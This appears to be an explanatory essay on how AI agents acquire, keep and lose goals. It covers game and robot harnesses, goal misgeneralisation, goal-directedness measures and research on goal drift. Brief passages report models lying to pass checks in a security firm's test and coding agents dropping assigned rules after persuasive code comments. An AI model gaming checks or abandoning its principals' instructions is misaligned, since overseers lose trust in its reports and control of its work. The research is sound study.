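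*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a more successful project by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. Zhang kept changing the harness during Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run through Pokémon Blue, then left it unchanged for a second run, which took 406.5 hours, about half as long as the first. The second run used the same game and a newer version of the model, so it can't show whether the harness was general.

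*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* considers the Claude project a better test of the underlying model because other projects give their models much more help. But Claude's harness has changed too. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, it is hard to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new aids, because the game takes too long and costs too much to test rigorously.

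By 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both finish Pokémon FireRed with harnesses that gave them only images of the game. In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze describes repeating Fable 5's run and reading its reasoning. At least 141 turns before the game gave it a parcel, the model had written down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. It also recognised a minor opponent and tried to remember his team.

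Fable 5 therefore needed fewer instructions partly because it already knew the game. But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because earlier Claude models had presumably read many of the same guides, and Anthropic says they struggled with FireRed even with extra tools. Even current models play slowly. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Opus 5 took 160,021 frames to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue, about four times the human record.

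### General aids for robot arms

With robot arms, the harness can still matter more than the model. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) reaches this conclusion from 60 simulated episodes, while Rodionov found the opposite. But Rodionov's agents all had the same basic tools, and the robot harnesses differed much more. One had the model command movements directly, another let it write code that could locate objects in 3D, and a third added a trained policy for grasping.

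StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, to measure how much of the difficulty lies in controlling the arms. With the reference harness, the model succeeded in 22.5% of 210 episodes. When the researchers let the model move objects along a chosen path without using an arm, it succeeded in 76.2%. The model usually chose the right action, but an arm might miss an object by a few millimetres or drop it on the way.

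The Auriga harness gives the model 3D measurements and a preview of each movement. If the result differs too much from the plan, the harness stops the arm and reports the difference. The model makes all decisions about the task. Auriga's success rate in the same episodes was 59.2%, which closes 68% of the gap between 22.5% and 76.2%.

The team used failures on RoboDojo to improve its harness, Auriga, over 13 iterations, but allowed no task-specific code or prompts. If a pin jammed, for example, they improved the tools for checking contact instead of adding a correction for that pin. They then froze the harness and ran 6,300 episodes. Auriga succeeded in 57.7%, compared with 22.5% for the reference harness on the same model, Astra. Auriga used a higher reasoning effort, which may explain part of the difference. PyRUA-Lean, another harness that used Astra at this higher effort, reached 50.4%.

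The developers had learned from failures on these tasks, so performance in changed scenes is a better test of generality. On the 12 tasks with both standard and randomised scenes, randomisation lowered Auriga's success rate by 6.7 percentage points, from 52.3% to 45.6%. Systems built on trained policies lost up to 33.9 points. Training still had advantages for exact movements. GO-3 Nano, which combines an agent with a trained model, succeeded in 76% of the precision tasks, compared with 38.5% for Auriga.

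The team also moved the frozen harness to RoboCasa365, where a one-armed robot on wheels works in simulated kitchens. It succeeded in 73.2% of 250 episodes. Two other agents using GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59.2% and 56.4%, even though they could hand difficult movements to a trained policy. This is good evidence that Auriga's tools are general, but the 73.2% probably overstates how well it would do in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the simulator provides the code that checks for success and live values of the conditions that code tests.

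## Is the system pursuing its goal or something that accompanied it in training?

A success rate like Auriga's measures how often a system reached the goal but doesn't show what the system was aiming at. Suppose the lamp in the two-room world is beside square 7, at the far right, in every training episode. A robot might learn to find the lamp and light it, or to go as far right as possible and then choose "use". Both habits earn the full reward every time, so only a test with the lamp somewhere else could show which one the robot had learned.

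### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test with the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't just memorise a route. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else scored, so the reward was correct. But in every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

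The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the intended one. An agent that gets stuck or dies in the new levels has a more ordinary problem, since its abilities have failed too.

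The success rate alone can be misleading here. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent, included to estimate how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't go back for the coin if it missed it.

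Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was trying to reach the end wall rather than move right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's value network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. So the part of the agent that chose actions and the value network had learned different substitutes for the coin.

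When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent ran past it much less often in the test, and more randomisation reduced this error further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere.

But small changes are not always enough. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse learned to go to that corner. It still relied partly on location when the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around the corner. This habit faded only when the region was quite large.

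In another maze, the agent was trained to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This isn't obviously a mistake, because "find yellow things" and "find lines" fit the training equally well, and only the designers know which they meant.

A system can also pursue a subgoal that was useful in training, even when it no longer helps. In one game, an agent was rewarded for opening chests and needed keys to open them. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

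### Looking for the levels where the wrong goal fails

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a remedy based on regret, which is how far an agent's score falls short of the best possible score. DeepMind also used regret to select AdA's training tasks. Suppose the coin is worth 1 point and lies at the right-hand end in 999 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right and misses the remaining coin averages 0.999, so training for a high average does little to change its behaviour. But its regret on that one level is 1, the maximum. A method that selects levels with high regret will keep training the agent on that level until it learns to get the coin.

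The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, agents trained with regret-based methods were more robust than agents trained on random levels, which misgeneralised. The regret-based methods did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, so the guarantee did not always apply. These methods also depend on the level generator. If it can't put the coin anywhere else, the agent has no regret to reduce, so someone still has to foresee that the coin might move.

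Goal misgeneralisation lowers an agent's score, but an agent can also pass the check without achieving the goal. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that when the security company Gray Swan (2026) tested models in 25 scenarios, the rate at which they did this ranged from 0.8% of cases for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### What does it take to have a goal?

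The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we are justified in treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and goals whenever doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this taking the "intentional stance". Most people take it when they predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it is trying to win, rather than by studying its circuits. Dennett would have accepted that the CoinRun agent had the goal of moving right, even though neither its designers nor its reward gave it that goal.

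Another view is that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal and this representation helps determine what the system does. A planner clearly meets this condition, because its search compares states with a stored goal.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay by the blogger Yvain, describes a robot that appears to have a goal but, Yvain concludes, has none and is just carrying out its program. The robot moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything whose blue value exceeds a threshold. An observer would naturally conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. However, if a grey projector displays a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram again and again and leaves the projector alone. If someone fits the robot with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots yellow things.

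In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai imagines a second robot with the same behaviour. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers worlds with fewer blue cells. On Dennett's view, attributing the goal of removing blue is equally justified for both robots, because it predicts their behaviour equally well (and fails for both in the room with the hologram). If a goal has to be represented inside the system, only Dai's robot has one.

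The difference matters if somebody changes the robots. If an engineer corrected the prediction in Dai's robot so that it no longer expected shooting a hologram to do anything, it would have no reason to shoot, and with a better model it might work out that it should destroy the projector. Yvain's robot has no prediction to correct, so its program would still make it fire even if it had a separate module that understood holograms perfectly. A system's behaviour in familiar conditions may therefore be enough to predict what it will do in similar ones, but its response to new information can depend on how it works inside.

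Examining a system's internals doesn't always show which goal it is pursuing, though. Someone who looked only at the CoinRun agent's value network would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

### How much does a goal help to predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify Dennett's idea by measuring how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume it has a certain goal than if we assume it acts at random.

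In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about its goal can only give each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumes that it wants cheese can give the direction of the cheese a higher probability, and 0.8 turns out to give the best predictions. The score for a prediction is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and the measure compares the average scores:

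- Assuming the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Assuming random movement: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Tasks with more decisions can produce higher scores because each decision adds evidence.

The same calculation shows why the CoinRun agent looked so good in training. Here are the scores for the goal of getting the cheese:

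| What the mouse does | Cheese on either side | Cheese always on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always goes right is indistinguishable from one that wants cheese. Moving the cheese lowers the first mouse's score to zero. The score in the last row is 0.69 because the measure treats avoiding something the same as pursuing it, although MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign would fix this.

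They also tested the measure in a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they made the goal area larger, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. They then used a program to search for the goal that best predicted the agent's movements. The score for that goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so reaching those particular squares described its behaviour better than the reward it was supposed to maximise.

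The measure depends on which goals the researchers consider. If an agent's own actions count as a possible goal, every perfectly predictable program gets the maximum score, because a program that always chooses "left" appears to have the goal of choosing "left". If the researchers leave out the agent's actual goal, they may wrongly conclude that it has none. MacDermott and colleagues think examining a network's internal workings could eventually avoid some of these problems, but in 2024 they considered measures of behaviour more practical.

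### Does a model use the abilities it has?

The mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time might be half-hearted, or it might have poor eyesight. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations by asking how much of its ability a model uses when someone gives it a goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

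If the mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time and its eyesight allows no better, it scores 1 on this measure. With perfect eyesight it would score 0.6, because random movement finds the cheese half the time and (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues gave language models three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
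|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height |
| Plan and execute | Also build these towers, despite distractions and actions that sometimes go wrong |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance |

Each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height, but a model can reduce the error by averaging repeated measurements. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm after one measurement and 0.2 cm after sixteen.

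To find out what a model could do, the researchers first tested it on each part of the task separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it made the same errors in the full task but otherwise chose perfectly. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm in total height, and the tallest pair is 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to reach 17.3 cm but its towers average only 16.4 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.4 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.61.

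The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks themselves. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one part of a larger task.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once. Two readings differed by only 0.12 cm, far less than the typical error, and another was 11.32 cm, taller than any block could be. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking any.

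High ability didn't guarantee high goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building the towers they were told to build, but no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and their ranking roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the measure captures a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

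The measure assumes that a model can work out how to combine the parts of a task, and that it makes a full effort when it does them separately. The researchers checked the first assumption by reading the models' reasoning, which nearly always contained a sensible approach. They couldn't test models with extended reasoning, because those models kept making up the simulator's replies, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A low score also doesn't mean that a model lacks goals. Its training may have given it the goal of keeping answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times.

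### Does a goal given at run time last?

A system can also begin with the right goal and gradually stop pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" in a simulated investment company. A language model managed a portfolio in three-month steps, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It also received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch to it.

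The researchers compared each model's investments with those it made without this pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its goal without the pressure, and 60% with it, had a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. They drifted much less when the instructions said this was their only goal and told them to ignore the other one.

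Even this clearer wording wasn't enough when the models had to pursue a temporary goal first. Each model had to make money until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though after the longest money-making phases it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. All the models were worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones.

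The models seemed to drift because they were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. Distance from the original instructions did not seem to fully explain the drift, because the models generally drifted much less when the researchers replaced the money-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length. If the copying explanation is right, goal drift resembles goal misgeneralisation, except that the agent picks up the misleading pattern while it works rather than in training.

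Newer models do better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many drifted too. Some stated the correct goal but still didn't sell the unsuitable shares. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the trading tests.

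Menon and colleagues also changed the goal from profit to low emissions by editing a model's instructions after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept making money, while the version of Claude with extended reasoning usually switched. The models were not told about the edit, so a model may have missed it among 15 steps of evidence for the old goal. Still, the first XLand agent coped with an equally abrupt change in its simpler world.

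In a simulated emergency room, where the models had to put insured patients first, most of them recovered much better after taking over from GPT-4o mini. But the task was simpler because it only involved sorting a queue, so this result doesn't show that drift is rare outside finance. The Gemini team's 27 hours in Minecraft aren't strong evidence of that either, because nobody in the game tried to persuade the agents to give up their goal of killing the dragon.

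Whether an agent keeps to its goal also depends on what the competing goal is. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents twelve programming requests and a rule to follow throughout, such as skipping a repeated security check to save time. Comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini followed the rule to skip the check at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. In at least some tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave way more easily to arguments for privacy or security than to arguments against them. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes dropped a privacy rule when comments argued that the data would be more useful without it.

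These agents had presumably learned in training to value security and privacy, and the comments gave them a reason to act on those values. Whether that counts as a failure is debatable. The strongest comments announced a mandatory company policy with immediate effect, which an agent could reasonably take for a newer instruction. But anyone who can edit the code could write such a comment, so an agent that always believes them is easy to manipulate.

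An agent's drift from its goal is hard to catch while it is happening because each step can look sensible by itself. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore trains a separate agent to watch the one doing the work and correct it when it strays. A check at the end could also find the drift, but by then the agent may have spent hours on the wrong goal.
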